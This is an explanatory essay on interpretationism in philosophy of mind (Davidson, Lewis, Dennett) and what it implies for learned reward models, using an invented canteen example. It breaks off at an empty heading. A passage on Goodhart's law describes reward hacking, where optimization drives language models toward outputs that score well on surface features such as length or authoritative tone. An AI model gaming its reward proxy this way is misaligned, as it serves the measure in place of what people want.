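# Preferences as the best interpretation of behavior: interpretationism, uniqueness and errors in learned reward models

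## What does it mean to say that preferences are the best fit to behavior?

Interpretationism is the view in the philosophy of mind that to have a belief or preference is to be best interpreted as having it. An interpretation assigns beliefs and preferences to a person in a way that makes sense of what they do and say. Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett developed the classic versions of the view in the 1970s and 1980s. Some philosophers call the same family of views "interpretivism".

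Interpretationism matters for any practice that infers what people want from their choices. Economists do this with purchases. AI developers do it on a large scale when they collect human judgments, fit a model to them, and train a chatbot to score well on that model. If interpretationism is right, there may be no separate record of people's preferences to check the result against.

### Preference, utility and reward models

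The entry *Preferences* (2006) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective comparison of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to someone. "I like cake" is not a preference in this sense because it doesn't compare cake with anything else. A utility function represents a person's preferences by giving X a higher number than Y exactly when the person prefers X to Y. If it represents only a ranking, only the order of the numbers matters, so 2 and 1 work as well as 200 and 1. Economists once used "utility" to mean an amount of pleasure, but they now start from preferences and use utility numbers to describe them.

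In an invented example, Mara eats in a canteen that offers fruit or cake, and someone records 100 of her lunches. Fruit comes first on the counter at half of them, and cake comes first at the other half.

| | Takes fruit | Takes cake |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit placed first (50 lunches) | 48 | 2 |
| Cake placed first (50 lunches) | 20 | 30 |
| All 100 lunches | 68 | 32 |

Mara says she prefers fruit, and she chooses it more often overall. But at 78 of the 100 lunches, she takes whatever comes first on the counter.

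A reward model is a learned function that scores outcomes or texts. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe how developers usually build and use one. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and engineers fit a scoring function r to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model the chance that a person picks A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

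P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The engineers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

The same fitting works on lunch choices. If the engineers record only "fruit" and "cake", the fitted score for fruit is 0.75 higher, which matches the choice of fruit at 68 lunches in 100. If they also record the placement, fruit scores 3.18 higher when fruit is first, and cake scores 0.41 higher when cake is first. Both models come from the same table, but the first always ranks fruit above cake, while the second ranks whichever dish is placed first higher.

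### Goodhart's law and the true objective

A reward model is a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of what they want. The standing worry about proxies is known as Goodhart's law. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The law is popularly stated as "a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure."

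*Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with skill, so the tallest candidates will usually not be the best. In an idealized case, a proxy score U equals the true value V plus a random error, and V and the error follow the same bell curve around zero. Candidates with a proxy score of 4 then have an average true value of only 2, because selecting for high U favors large positive errors as well as high V.

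A worse failure occurs when optimization moves outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. Wang and colleagues describe how this happens in language models. Early in training, high reward correlates with real quality. Strong optimization then pushes the model toward outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, and whose scores depend mostly on surface features such as length or an authoritative tone.

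Every one of these statements compares a true goal with a proxy. In MIRI's *New paper* (2018), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about research on Goodhart's law, V stands for the true goal and U for the proxy. Wang and colleagues write r\* for the "true, unobserved objective" and define the proxy gap as r\* minus the proxy reward. Even results that soften the law make this comparison. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka on when strong optimization breaks the correlation between proxy and goal. Whether it does depends on how often extreme values occur in the goal and in the discrepancy between goal and proxy. If extremes are more common in the goal, optimizing the proxy stays useful. Applying this result requires a goal that already has a value for every outcome.

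"Unobserved" is a mild word here. Plenty of things go unobserved and exist all the same. The harder possibility is that Mara's head contains no ranking of fruit and cake at all, only nerves and habits that produce the table above. V minus U would then be a subtraction with one term missing. What does the proxy miss in that case? One might conclude that it misses nothing and that no reward model can be wrong about her. But a model that scored cake ten points above fruit would be a bad model of Mara, who took fruit 68 times, and any account of preference should be able to say why. (Charlie Steiner, who writes on AI alignment, has tried to restate Goodhart's law without a V.)

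### Three answers

One answer is that V exists, because preferences are inner states that cause choices. Dietrich and List (2016) defend this position, which they call mentalism, in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. They explain a colleague's trip to a coffee shop by his preference for coffee and his belief that the office has none, and they take both states to be as real as electrons, which nobody observes directly either. They argue from three premises: the best theories of economic choice all posit something that plays the role of a preference; in any normal science, people provisionally accept as real whatever the best theories posit, unless they have reason to doubt the theories; and economics is a normal science. The argument depends most on the second premise, which an economist who regards choice models as convenient summaries will reject.

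Mentalism requires preferences to be real states that motivate action, but the brain need not contain a list of scores. Dietrich and List distinguish the mind from the brain and reject the program of replacing talk of preferences with talk of neurons.

For a mentalist, then, Mara's lunch choices are effects of her mental states and evidence about them. Perhaps a settled preference for fruit causes most of her choices, and a habit of reaching for the nearest dish causes the others. Perhaps she wants cake, but feels awkward walking past the fruit when it comes first. Whichever explanation is true was already true before anyone recorded her choices. Her own statement is testimony from someone with unusually good access to the facts.

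A second answer drops the inner state and defines preference in terms of choice. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed this in 1938, and the tradition that followed is called revealed preference. On the simplest definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she chooses X from some set that also contains Y. Mara has taken fruit when she could have had cake, and cake when she could have had fruit. By this definition each is at least as good as the other, so she is indifferent between them, but indifference doesn't explain the 48 out of 50.

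The natural fix is to describe the options more finely. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* repeats Kenneth Arrow's requirement that the description include "everything that matters to the agent". "Fruit placed first" and "fruit placed second" then become different options. If we also infer preferences from what Mara chooses most of the time instead of from single choices, she prefers first-placed fruit to second-placed cake, and first-placed cake to second-placed fruit. These preferences fit the record, but we can no longer say that the counter distracted her, because her choices now define what she prefers. Arrow's rule also presupposes an answer to the disputed question of whether placement matters to Mara or merely affects her.

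It is unclear how her statement that she prefers fruit fits into this scheme. A strict reading excludes it, while a looser one treats it as another piece of behavior that counts the same as reaching for a plate.

Revealed preference has defenders among philosophers as well as economists. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that the mentalist reading relies on contentious claims about the mental causes of choice, and that these claims are false of much unreflective decision-making and many reasoned choices. Thoma holds that the preferences in a decision model should summarize choice behavior, and that anyone who wants a psychological explanation can infer deeper attitudes from the pattern of choices. A standard objection to revealed preference is that people have preferences about matters they never choose, such as whether a hurricane strikes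 Puerto Rico.

The remaining answer, interpretationism, is that Mara's preferences are whatever the best interpretation of her choices and speech ascribes to her. In *Belief*, a recent defense of the view, Mölder states the standard as what is "canonically ascribable" to a person. An ascription meets this standard if it coherently combines the available sources of information, such as the person's behavior, the stimuli affecting her, her background and her other mental states, and would not need revision if someone actually made it.

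Several readings of Mara are available:

- She prefers fruit, and she also tends to grab whatever comes first.
- She prefers to take the first dish, with some leaning toward fruit.
- She prefers cake, takes fruit when it comes first because passing it over is awkward, and says "fruit" because it sounds healthier.

Each of them fits both the table and the remark, but they have different drawbacks. The interpretationist holds that whichever is best, given everything Mara does and says, is true of her. The 100 lunches are a small part of that evidence, which also includes what she buys on the way home and whether she complains when the fruit runs out.

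The three answers partly overlap. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, point out that Lewis regarded degrees of belief and desire as psychologically real, so an interpretationist can agree with a mentalist that preferences exist and explain choices. Francesco Guala defends another answer, that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can be produced by different underlying mechanisms, rather than mental states or regularities in behavior.

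### Finding out what someone prefers, and making it so

Mentalists and interpretationists agree that people learn about preferences through interpretation. An economist who believes in inner preferences still has to work out Mara's from what she does and says, and will prefer a reading that makes sense of her. Interpretationists also hold that interpretation determines what the preferences are.

Dietrich and List make a similar distinction within revealed preference theory, between the thesis that economists' only evidence is choices and the thesis that economic theories are only about choices. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, just as an archaeologist uses pots as evidence of how people lived. Dietrich and List illustrate this with Amartya Sen's dinner guest, who takes the medium apple when the host offers a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when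 only the medium and the small remain. The guest may be following a norm of politeness, or may have complicated preferences that depend on which other apples are on offer, and we can't determine which from the choices alone. Dietrich and List conclude that the researcher should look for more evidence, because there can be a real difference between the two explanations. An interpretationist will also want that evidence, but disagrees about what would make one explanation correct once all the evidence is in.

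In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl and must work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. Lewis is asking "how do the facts determine these facts?" rather than how anyone could discover them. The interpreter is only a device for making that question vivid, as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also stress.

Finding the preferences that best fit behavior is roughly like finding the line that best fits a set of data points. The line isn't part of the data, but once we choose a standard of fit, there is a fact about which line fits best, and someone who draws it by eye can get it wrong. The best line can change if we choose a different standard.

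Some philosophers who use the vocabulary of interpretation do not make the stronger claim. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne states the view as an equivalence: someone believes something if and only if an ideal, suitably informed interpreter would be disposed to attribute that belief. He declines to say that the interpreter's verdict makes the belief exist, partly because the interpreter has beliefs of her own, so facts about belief appear on both sides. This difficulty is less pressing for Lewis's version, which relies on the principles of good interpretation and does not need an interpreter. On Byrne's formulation, however, Lewis does not count as an interpretivist.

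Mölder answers a related challenge from the philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko. If ordinary people's interpretations settle what someone believes, those interpretations can't be mistaken. If only an idealized interpreter's verdict counts, the facts about belief may be very different from anything ordinary people would say. Mölder replies that the canonical standard lies between the two, because careless ascriptions fail it but ordinary people can in principle meet it. Whether such a reply carries over to machine learning is a practical matter, since a reward model is an actual interpretation made from limited data. Can a reward model be wrong about what Mara prefers, when her preferences are just what the best interpretation ascribes to her?

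The standards for the "best" interpretation may not pick out a single one. Williams, in *Mindreading Simulation and Interpretation*, argues that requiring a person's choices and beliefs to fit together rationally leaves the correct interpretation underdetermined, even in ideal conditions, so a further criterion is needed. Underdetermination means that the evidence allowed to the interpreter fits more than one interpretation, and more evidence or a better criterion might resolve it. Indeterminacy is more serious, because it means there is no fact about which of several interpretations is correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces to W. V. Quine and Davidson the thesis that there is never a unique, correct way to determine what a person means and believes. These problems leave open whether Mara has a unique best interpretation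 and, if two interpretations tie, whether there is still something she prefers.

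## How do Davidson, Lewis and Dennett get from behavior to preferences?

Whether Mara has a single best interpretation depends on what evidence an interpreter may use and which rules the interpreter must follow. Davidson, Lewis and Dennett differ on both, but all three start from the problem that people act on their beliefs as well as their preferences. Mara takes the fruit because of what she wants and what she believes about the dishes, so an interpreter who is wrong about her beliefs can often still explain the choice by making a compensating mistake about her desires. The same problem arises with speech, because she agrees with a sentence based on what she takes it to mean and what she thinks is true. A mistake about what she takes it to mean can offset a mistake about what she thinks is true.

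### Davidson begins with sentences

Rabinowicz's *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation* compares Davidson's procedure with two earlier ones. Quine asked how a translator could learn an unknown language by watching which sentences its speakers accept and reject. His answer was to limit how far the speakers' beliefs may differ from the translator's. Frank Ramsey asked how to separate a person's beliefs from their desires, and proposed studying their preferences among gambles. If those preferences are consistent in certain ways, one can work out from them how likely the person thinks an event is and how much the person values each prize. Davidson wanted to find meanings, beliefs and desires together, and worked on a method for this from 1978 into the 1990s.

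Davidson could not use choices between gambles as his evidence, because an experimenter who offers Mara "cake if it rains, fruit if it doesn't" already shares a language with her. He started instead from which of two sentences a speaker would rather have true. An interpreter could in principle know that Mara prefers the truth of one string of sounds to the truth of another without knowing what either means. Davidson acknowledged that this preference is a mental attitude rather than a bodily movement, but he only wanted to avoid evidence that already includes what her attitudes are about.

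The interpreter then works in three steps:

1. Find the words that build sentences out of other sentences, such as "not", "and" and "or".
2. Use decision theory to work out how strongly the speaker believes each sentence and how much she wants it to be true.
3. Work out what the sentences mean.

Davidson takes his decision theory from Richard Jeffrey, who treated propositions as the things people have preferences about. In Jeffrey's theory the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by how likely the person thinks each of them is. For two propositions A and B that can't both be true:

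U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The interpreter can't apply this formula without knowing which word means "or". Knowing one connective is enough to begin with if it is "not both" or "neither … nor", because logicians can define all the others from either one alone.

Davidson needed three attempts to find a suitable way to identify a logical connective from a speaker's preferences. In a lecture in the summer of 1978, he proposed looking for "neither … nor". Joining a sentence to itself with this connective negates it, since "neither p nor p" means "not p". His test relied on the rule that someone prefers p to q exactly when they prefer not-q to not-p. Rabinowicz finds two faults in the test. First, the rule holds only if the speaker regards p and q as independent, meaning that learning one would not change her confidence in the other. Second, "not both" also passes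 the test, since "not both p and p" means "not p" too.

In the fall of 1979, in an Oslo lecture that he never published, Davidson turned to "either … or, but not both". He assumed that a sentence of this form always ranks somewhere between the two sentences it joins. The logician Stig Kanger showed him in Oslo that it doesn't. Rabinowicz illustrates the point with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 2 and 3. Suppose they are that the canteen serves soup, fish or curry:

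| Sentence | True if the canteen serves | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| p | soup or fish | 1 |
| q | soup or curry | 1.5 |
| Exactly one of p and q | fish or curry | 2.5 |

Soup makes both p and q true, so "exactly one of p and q" excludes soup, the worst outcome, and ranks above both p and q. An interpreter using Davidson's test would therefore reject the word the test was meant to identify.

By the spring of 1980, when he lectured in Uppsala with Kanger as his host, Davidson had switched to "not both", and he kept it in all his later work on the subject. The new test compares sentences with one that is true whatever happens. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of such a sentence is the average over everything that might happen, so p and not-p can't both rank above it. Davidson credited Kanger with refuting the earlier attempt and refining this one. The change affected how the interpreter begins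 interpreting the language, but not the later steps.

Rabinowicz shows that "neither … nor" passes even the final test unless one adds a further condition, and that a phrase such as "it is impossible that both" may pass even with that condition. He suggests treating the identification as a hypothesis and carrying on. If the speaker's preferences then fail to fit Jeffrey's axioms, the interpreter goes back and tries another word.

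With the connectives in hand, the interpreter can separate belief from desire. Set the desirability of a certain truth at 0, and suppose that a sentence p comes out at 3 and its negation at −1. One of the two must be true, so their weighted average has to be 0, which happens only if the speaker gives p a probability of 1/4. (A representation theorem states when a ranking of sentences yields numbers like these, and how far it settles them.)

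The last step uses the principle of charity. The interpreter already knows how confident Mara is of each sentence in different circumstances, and now looks for meanings that make the sentences she accepts mostly true. Connections between sentences help with more abstract words. In Davidson's example, one sentence seems to mean that there is a patter on the roof and another that it is raining, so confidence in the first ought to raise confidence in the second. Once the sentences have meanings, the interpreter can tell that when Mara wants a certain string of sounds to be true, she wants fruit.

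Davidson's procedure is weakest at its first step, from behavior to preferences among uninterpreted sentences. He doesn't explain how anyone would observe such a preference, and Hattiangadi and Stefánsson ask how the interpreter could tell whether a person picks a sentence because she believes it or because she wants it to be true. So Davidson mainly shows how to get from preferences among sentences the interpreter doesn't yet understand to preferences about fruit and cake.

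### Charity and humanity

The philosopher Neil Wilson gave charity its name, and later writers have meant different things by it. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, treats Wilson's principle as significantly different from the versions familiar from Quine and Davidson. Byrne repeats Simon Blackburn's distinction between charity, which makes the person right as often as possible, and humanity, which makes the person as intelligible as possible. Suppose a cook whom Mara trusts tells her, falsely, that the cake contains no sugar. An interpreter who counts only truths will be reluctant to say that she believes it, but one who follows humanity will readily ascribe the false belief to her, since most people in her position would have made the same mistake.

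Quine leaned toward the principle of humanity. Rabinowicz reports that Quine's translator imagines himself in the speaker's situation and ascribes to the speaker the beliefs he himself would have had there. Quine also allowed a less charitable reading when it is strikingly simpler, whereas Davidson makes charity much harder to set aside. Davidson too makes allowances for a person's history, but on Rabinowicz's reading he does so more readily for needs and values than for beliefs.

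Lewis gave a crude version and a better version of the principle of charity. In the crude version, the interpreter attributes their own beliefs and desires to Karl, the person being interpreted, wherever the other constraints allow. In the better version, the interpreter looks for a shared method of learning from experience that would lead each of them from their own evidence to roughly the beliefs they hold. The interpreter also looks for shared basic values that would produce both people's desires, given their different beliefs. The match is only approximate, because upbringing can teach someone to distrust hasty generalizations or to like raw eel. The standard is still the interpreter's own opinion of what is reasonable, which Lewis defended on the ground that the alternative is to use an opinion the interpreter doesn't hold.

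### Lewis begins with all the physical facts

Lewis gives his interpreter far more evidence than Davidson does. It includes how Karl moves, what light and sound reach him, the masses and charges of the particles in his body, his whole physical history, and what would have caused what if things had been different. It leaves out only descriptions that presuppose facts about his mind. For example, the evidence can include the path Karl's fingers follow but not the fact that he signs a check, because signing a check involves an intention.

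Lewis also reverses Davidson's order. His favored method settles Karl's beliefs and desires first, treating speech as one more kind of behavior to explain, and then works out what his words mean. Suppose Karl wants not to shout "Ionlay!" unless a lion is present, expects others to want the same, and comes to believe that a lion is present when he hears the shout. Then "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present. Lewis thought that Davidson's order put too much weight on language as the way people show their beliefs. On Lewis's method, Mara's remark that she prefers fruit has no special authority at first. The interpreter has to explain it along with her other behavior, such as reaching for a plate.

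The 1974 paper required that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, raising it should have been the option with the highest expected utility. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, reconstructs a fuller version from Lewis's later papers. On a simplified model, an interpretation consists of two functions. P gives a probability to each possible world, meaning each complete way that things might be, and U gives each world a value. After evidence e, the value of an action b is the sum over all worlds w:

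V(b, e) = Σ P(w | b and e) × U(w)

P and U fit Karl if, for any evidence he might receive, including evidence he never gets, he would then do something that has the highest value. Mara might see the fruit first, hear that it is a week old, or learn that the canteen has moved the cake behind a pillar. The same P and U must fit what she would do in every case. Elliott gives the example of a man who fears clowns but never meets one. Part of what makes it true that he fears them is that he would run if the circus came to town.

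Many pairs of beliefs and desires can fit the same behavior. Mara might choose the fruit over the cake because she wants to stay healthy and thinks she has a 90% chance of doing so if she eats the fruit and 60% if she eats the cake. If health is worth 1 and illness 0, the fruit scores 0.9 and the cake 0.6. But she might instead want to be ill and think that the fruit brings a 90% chance of illness and the cake 60%. If illness is worth 1 and health 0, the scores are the same. New evidence may not separate the two explanations either. With strange enough initial expectations, a Mara who wants to be ill could take other people's good health as a sign that the fruit is working slowly.

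Lewis therefore added what he later called principles of humanity, though he never wrote out the full list. These principles favor some beliefs and desires over others, whatever their causes and effects. They limit a person's basic desires. Lewis thought a basic desire for a saucer of mud, for example, would be unintelligible. They also limit what a person finds plausible before seeing any evidence, and the illness reading of Mara violates this limit. Finally, they count against gerrymandered contents, such as a basic desire to live a long life unless one was born on a Monday, in which case to live for an even number of weeks. On Elliott's account, fit takes priority, and these principles mainly help choose among interpretations that fit equally well.

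### Karl and the typical human

The procedure so far considers Karl by himself, which Lewis (1983) decided was an error in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*. His example is a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what it does in calculators of this model. Suppose one 58C is defective when it leaves the factory, so that the state does something else in it. Someone who studied only that calculator would have no reason to connect the state with the number. Lewis holds that the calculator still has the number in its register, because it is in the state that plays that role in 58Cs generally.

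He says the same about people. Karl might want to be famous even though the best interpretation of Karl alone wouldn't include that desire. He only needs to be in the physical state that, in people generally, best fits the role of a desire for fame.

The theory behind this is analytic functionalism. Ordinary people tacitly understand how perceptions, beliefs, desires and actions normally affect one another. Philosophers call this shared understanding folk psychology, and it gives each mental state a typical causal role. In Elliott's summary, Lewis's interpreter spells out these roles, restates them in terms a physicist could accept, finds the physical states that fill them well enough in Karl's kind, and then checks which of those states Karl is in.

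Suppose some brain state normally makes people reach for fruit, ask for it and miss it when it runs out. Mara is in that state, but because of some quirk, it has little effect on what she reaches for. An interpreter who saw only what she ate for lunch might conclude that she wants cake. On Lewis's view, she wants fruit and her behavior is atypical.

This correction works only for exceptional cases, because a state can't be the desire for fruit if it doesn't play that role in most people. Lewis also admits that it may be unclear which kind to use, since Karl belongs to broader and narrower ones. If human brains turned out to differ enormously, the kind might include only Karl as he is and as he could have been, and the correction would make little difference.

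Interpretationism needs a slight restatement to cover Lewis's version, which compares whole schemes. Each scheme assigns beliefs and desires to every member of a kind on the basis of their physical states. Mara's preferences are the ones the best scheme assigns to her, even if a different assignment would fit her own behavior better.

### What Lewis did not claim

Lewis said that the right beliefs and desires to attribute to a person are roughly those that best rationalize the person's behavior, but an interpretation can also rationalize too much. The relevant standards are those of folk psychology, and ordinary people know that everyone makes mistakes. According to folk psychology, people have "a modicum of rationality", a phrase of Lewis's that Elliott quotes. Critics often take Lewis to say that a person's beliefs and desires are the ones that would make the person as rational as possible,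 but Elliott finds no passage in which Lewis says this.

The critics have some excuse, because in the 1974 paper Lewis asks that the agent maximize expected utility without adding, as he did almost everywhere else, that this model is an idealization. Elliott blames the paper for much of the confusion. Lewis wrote it as part of a conversation with Davidson and later thought he had conceded too much.

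The correction affects how we interpret Mara's lunches. On Elliott's account, a person can fall short of perfect rationality either by having the lapses that folk psychology expects of a typical human or by departing from what is typical. If people generally drift toward the nearest dish, an interpreter who supplied a hidden reason for each of the 30 times Mara took cake when it was placed first would over-rationalize her.

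Elliott also rejects some other common accounts. Anandi Hattiangadi has presented Lewis's theory as a vote, in which one voter ranks interpretations by how well Karl's beliefs suit his evidence and another by how well his attitudes explain his behavior. Elliott objects that neither ranking considers what Karl would have done with different evidence, which is central to fit. Other critics think the interpreter must know what Karl sees and which options he thinks he has before applying any rules. On Elliott's reading, the interpreter works out experiences, options, beliefs and desires together. Lewis also did not rely on a representation theorem to extract beliefs and desires from choices, contrary to what Hattiangadi and Stefánsson suppose.

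### Dennett begins with prediction

Dennett asks what an observer needs to assume to predict something. Byrne recounts Dennett's three strategies for predicting the moves of a chess-playing computer. An observer who takes the physical stance works from the computer's physical makeup, and one who takes the design stance works from knowledge of how it is designed to operate. Both strategies are hopelessly laborious. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the computer as an opponent that knows the position and wants to win, and so expects it to make a good move.

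Dennett's *True Believers* (1979) turned this strategy into an account of belief. To have a belief is to be a system whose behavior the strategy reliably predicts and whose "best (most predictive) interpretation", in Dennett's words as quoted by Byrne, includes that belief. Dennett gives no special procedure for finding that interpretation. Byrne thinks he has in mind an idealized version of how people already interpret one another, with perfect attention and no slips. Davidson's interpreter, by contrast, is like a scientist arriving in a completely strange land.

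In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains when an interpretation that predicts well describes a real pattern and is not just convenient. He prints six frames, each made of 900 black and white dots. The same program produced them all by drawing five black bars and then adding random noise, in a different amount for each frame. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, a shorter message can give the rule for drawing the bars and list the exceptions. As the noise increases, the list grows until this message is no shorter than the dot-by-dot copy. For Dennett, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a bit-by-bit copy, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description. Giving each frame a one-letter name would not count, because naming every possible frame would require names 900 bits long.

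Dennett then extends the argument from dots to minds using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of about 10 trillion of these cells, which at a millimeter each would fill a screen three kilometers across. The rule predicts every cell perfectly, but using it means tracking trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who realizes that the computer is playing chess can predict its next move by working out the best move for White. That prediction will sometimes fail, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine, but it takes far less work. Dennett thinks we save just as much work when we predict people this way. Anyone can predict that a man will duck when a brick flies at him, though nobody could do so by tracing the light from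 the brick through his nerves.

Two observers can find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones, who uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, and Brown, who uses a more complicated one with fewer errors. If they bet on Mara's lunches, Jones bets on fruit every day and wins 68 times in 100. Brown bets on whichever dish comes first and wins 78 times, but he has to look at the counter. Dennett would say that both have found a real pattern, since both do better than chance. Which pattern to use depends on how much an error matters and how much trouble the observer is willing to take.

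Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objects that this notion of a pattern is too weak to support the realism Dennett wants from it, and that Dennett avoids saying exactly how the intentional level relates to the physical ones. The notion does exclude astrology, since, as Dennett points out, astrologers have an elaborate system of patterns but nobody has ever grown rich by betting on them. But the test is easy enough that Jones's pattern passes as well as Brown's, so compression alone can show that a reading of Mara captures a real pattern without showing that it is the best reading.

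### Inner states and patterns

Of the three, only Lewis counts the state of Mara's brain as evidence from the outset. Byrne notes that Davidson and Dennett both think an interpreter doesn't need to examine a person's brain. Dennett agrees that a physiologist with unlimited time would predict Mara better than Jones or Brown, but the physiologist would be predicting nerves and muscles and would no longer be taking the intentional stance. If two readings explain equally well everything Mara does and would do, Davidson and Dennett have no further evidence for choosing between them, while Lewis can ask which physical states she is in and what those states do in other people.

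Davidson, Lewis and Dennett use different evidence because they have different views of what a preference is. Lewis, a realist about beliefs and desires, took them to be inner states that cause behavior. Elliott stresses that these states need not contain sentences or pictures of what they are about. We describe them by their contents much as we describe temperatures by numbers, without supposing that the air contains numbers.

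Dennett compares beliefs to centers of gravity, abstract points that physicists use even though nobody could find one by taking an object apart. He calls his position mild realism and counts Davidson as somewhat more of a realist than himself. Both think that we use talk of beliefs to measure something spread through a person's dispositions to behave. Dennett still thinks beliefs have effects. For example, a sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and the best explanation is that more people in New York come to believe that lunch is free.

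### How much each leaves unsettled

Davidson accepts that several interpretations of a person can be equally good, but he does not think this makes beliefs and desires any less real. He compares the interpretations to temperature scales, since 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius are the same temperature. In the same way, two interpreters may use different sentences to keep track of the same thoughts. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that critics doubt whether the indeterminacy in Davidson's theory is so superficial.

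Dennett thinks the comparison is flawed because rival interpretations can make different predictions. In his example, Brown and Jones agree about most of what a woman called Ella believes and wants, but Brown's interpretation predicts that she will kill herself and Jones's predicts that she won't. If she does, Brown's prediction was correct, but Jones may have been right on other occasions, such as when Brown wrongly expected her to order the steak and not the lobster. Dennett holds that as long as each of them predicts some of the disputed cases correctly, and neither can find a pattern in his errors that would help him improve, no deeper fact makes one of them right about what Ella really believed.

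Dennett thinks a reading is bad if an interpreter can save it only by inventing ever stranger beliefs, such as that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil. He also argues that two readings could, in principle, predict a person's behavior equally well even after every available improvement, but he doesn't produce an actual person for whom this is true. Mara's lunches aren't an example. Brown and Jones bet differently only when cake comes first. Brown wins more of those bets, and Jones could catch up by glancing at the counter.

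Lewis accepts less indeterminacy than Davidson or Dennett. He grants that there may be several equally good ways to divide Karl's sentences into meaningful parts, and that different compromises may be equally good when no interpretation satisfies all the constraints perfectly. He suggests the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example of the second case. One interpretation might give the thief sensible desires but leave his thefts hard to explain, while another explains the thefts by giving him desires that make little sense. But Lewis refuses to accept that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believes and wants. If someone proved that the known constraints allow this, he would conclude that some constraint was missing.

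Lewis calls this a credo. He doesn't argue that the missing constraint must exist, and he gives no way of telling when the list of constraints is complete. Davidson could reply that a proof that two interpretations fit equally well might show only that they do, and not that a constraint is missing.

By 1983 Lewis held that if several schemes of interpretation do tie for best and conflict, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to the extent of the conflict. We may cautiously credit him with only the attitudes that all the tied schemes assign or, more daringly, with every attitude that any of them assigns. Suppose that two readings of Mara's behavior tie, one that she prefers fruit and the other that she prefers whichever dish comes first. Under the cautious policy, she prefers fruit when fruit comes first and has no definite preference when cake does. Under the daring policy, she has both preferences,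 and they conflict at half her lunches.

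## What makes one interpretation better than another, and which choices then count as mistakes?

Two readings of Mara tie only under some way of scoring them. Davidson, Lewis and Dennett never reduced their standards to a formula, but five considerations recur in their work:

- Predictive fit: how well the interpretation predicts what the person does.
- Simplicity: how little information an interpreter needs to state it.
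- Stability: whether the same beliefs and preferences keep predicting the person when circumstances change, including in circumstances that never come about.
- Charity: how reasonable the person's beliefs and desires are on that interpretation.
- Speech: how well the interpretation agrees with what the person says about herself.

We can measure fit and simplicity in bits, and Mara's lunches are few enough to score by hand.

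### Scoring the lunches

Suppose a canteen worker wants to send the record of Mara's choices to a colleague who already knows which dish came first each day. If neither knows what she tends to take, the worker needs one bit per lunch (1 for fruit, 0 for cake), or 100 bits in all. If they share an interpretation that gives probabilities, the worker can use a shorter code, in which a choice with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. Expected choices then take less than one bit and surprising ones more.

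One interpretation is that Mara prefers fruit but sometimes chooses cake by mistake, at random and regardless of the order of the dishes. The best fit is then a 68% chance that she chooses fruit at any lunch. With that probability, each fruit choice takes 0.56 bits to encode, each cake choice takes 1.64 bits, and the whole record takes about 90 bits.

Now suppose she prefers fruit by odds of 4 to 1 and is also drawn to whichever dish comes first, which multiplies that dish's odds by 6. When fruit comes first, the odds of fruit are 24 to 1, or 96%. When cake comes first, they are 4 to 6, or 40%. These figures match the record exactly (48 of 50 lunches and 20 of 50), and encoding the choices now takes about 61 bits.

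The pull adds a second fitted number. A common rule in statistics sets a penalty of ½ log₂(n) bits for each number fitted to n observations, which is about 3.3 bits for 100 lunches.

| Interpretation | Fitted numbers | Bits to encode the choices | Total, with the numbers | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every lunch is a coin toss | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Prefers fruit, slips at random | 1 | 90 | 94 | 6 |
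| Takes the first dish, slips at random | 1 | 76 | 79 | 21 |
| Prefers fruit 4 to 1, with a 6 to 1 pull toward the first dish | 2 | 61 | 67 | 33 |
| Wants whatever the position favors | 2 | 61 | 67 | 33 |

On its own, the order of the dishes predicts Mara's choices better than a preference for fruit does. But once the interpretation includes the effect of order, adding the preference for fruit saves another 15 bits in describing her choices and takes about 3 bits to state, so it belongs in the interpretation.

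To reproduce all 100 choices, an interpreter would have to add a special reason for every lunch that the general pattern fails to predict, and stating those reasons would generally take at least as many bits as they saved. The interpretation that does best on the whole record therefore still predicts some lunches wrongly, and any one of those choices may be a mistake, meaning that Mara chose something other than what she prefers.

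The 3.3 bits cover only the fitted numbers. They leave out ideas such as "fruit", "first" and "pull", and the number of bits those ideas need depends on the language in which the interpreter states them. There is also a general proof that fit and simplicity alone cannot separate what people want from their errors.

### Competent preferences

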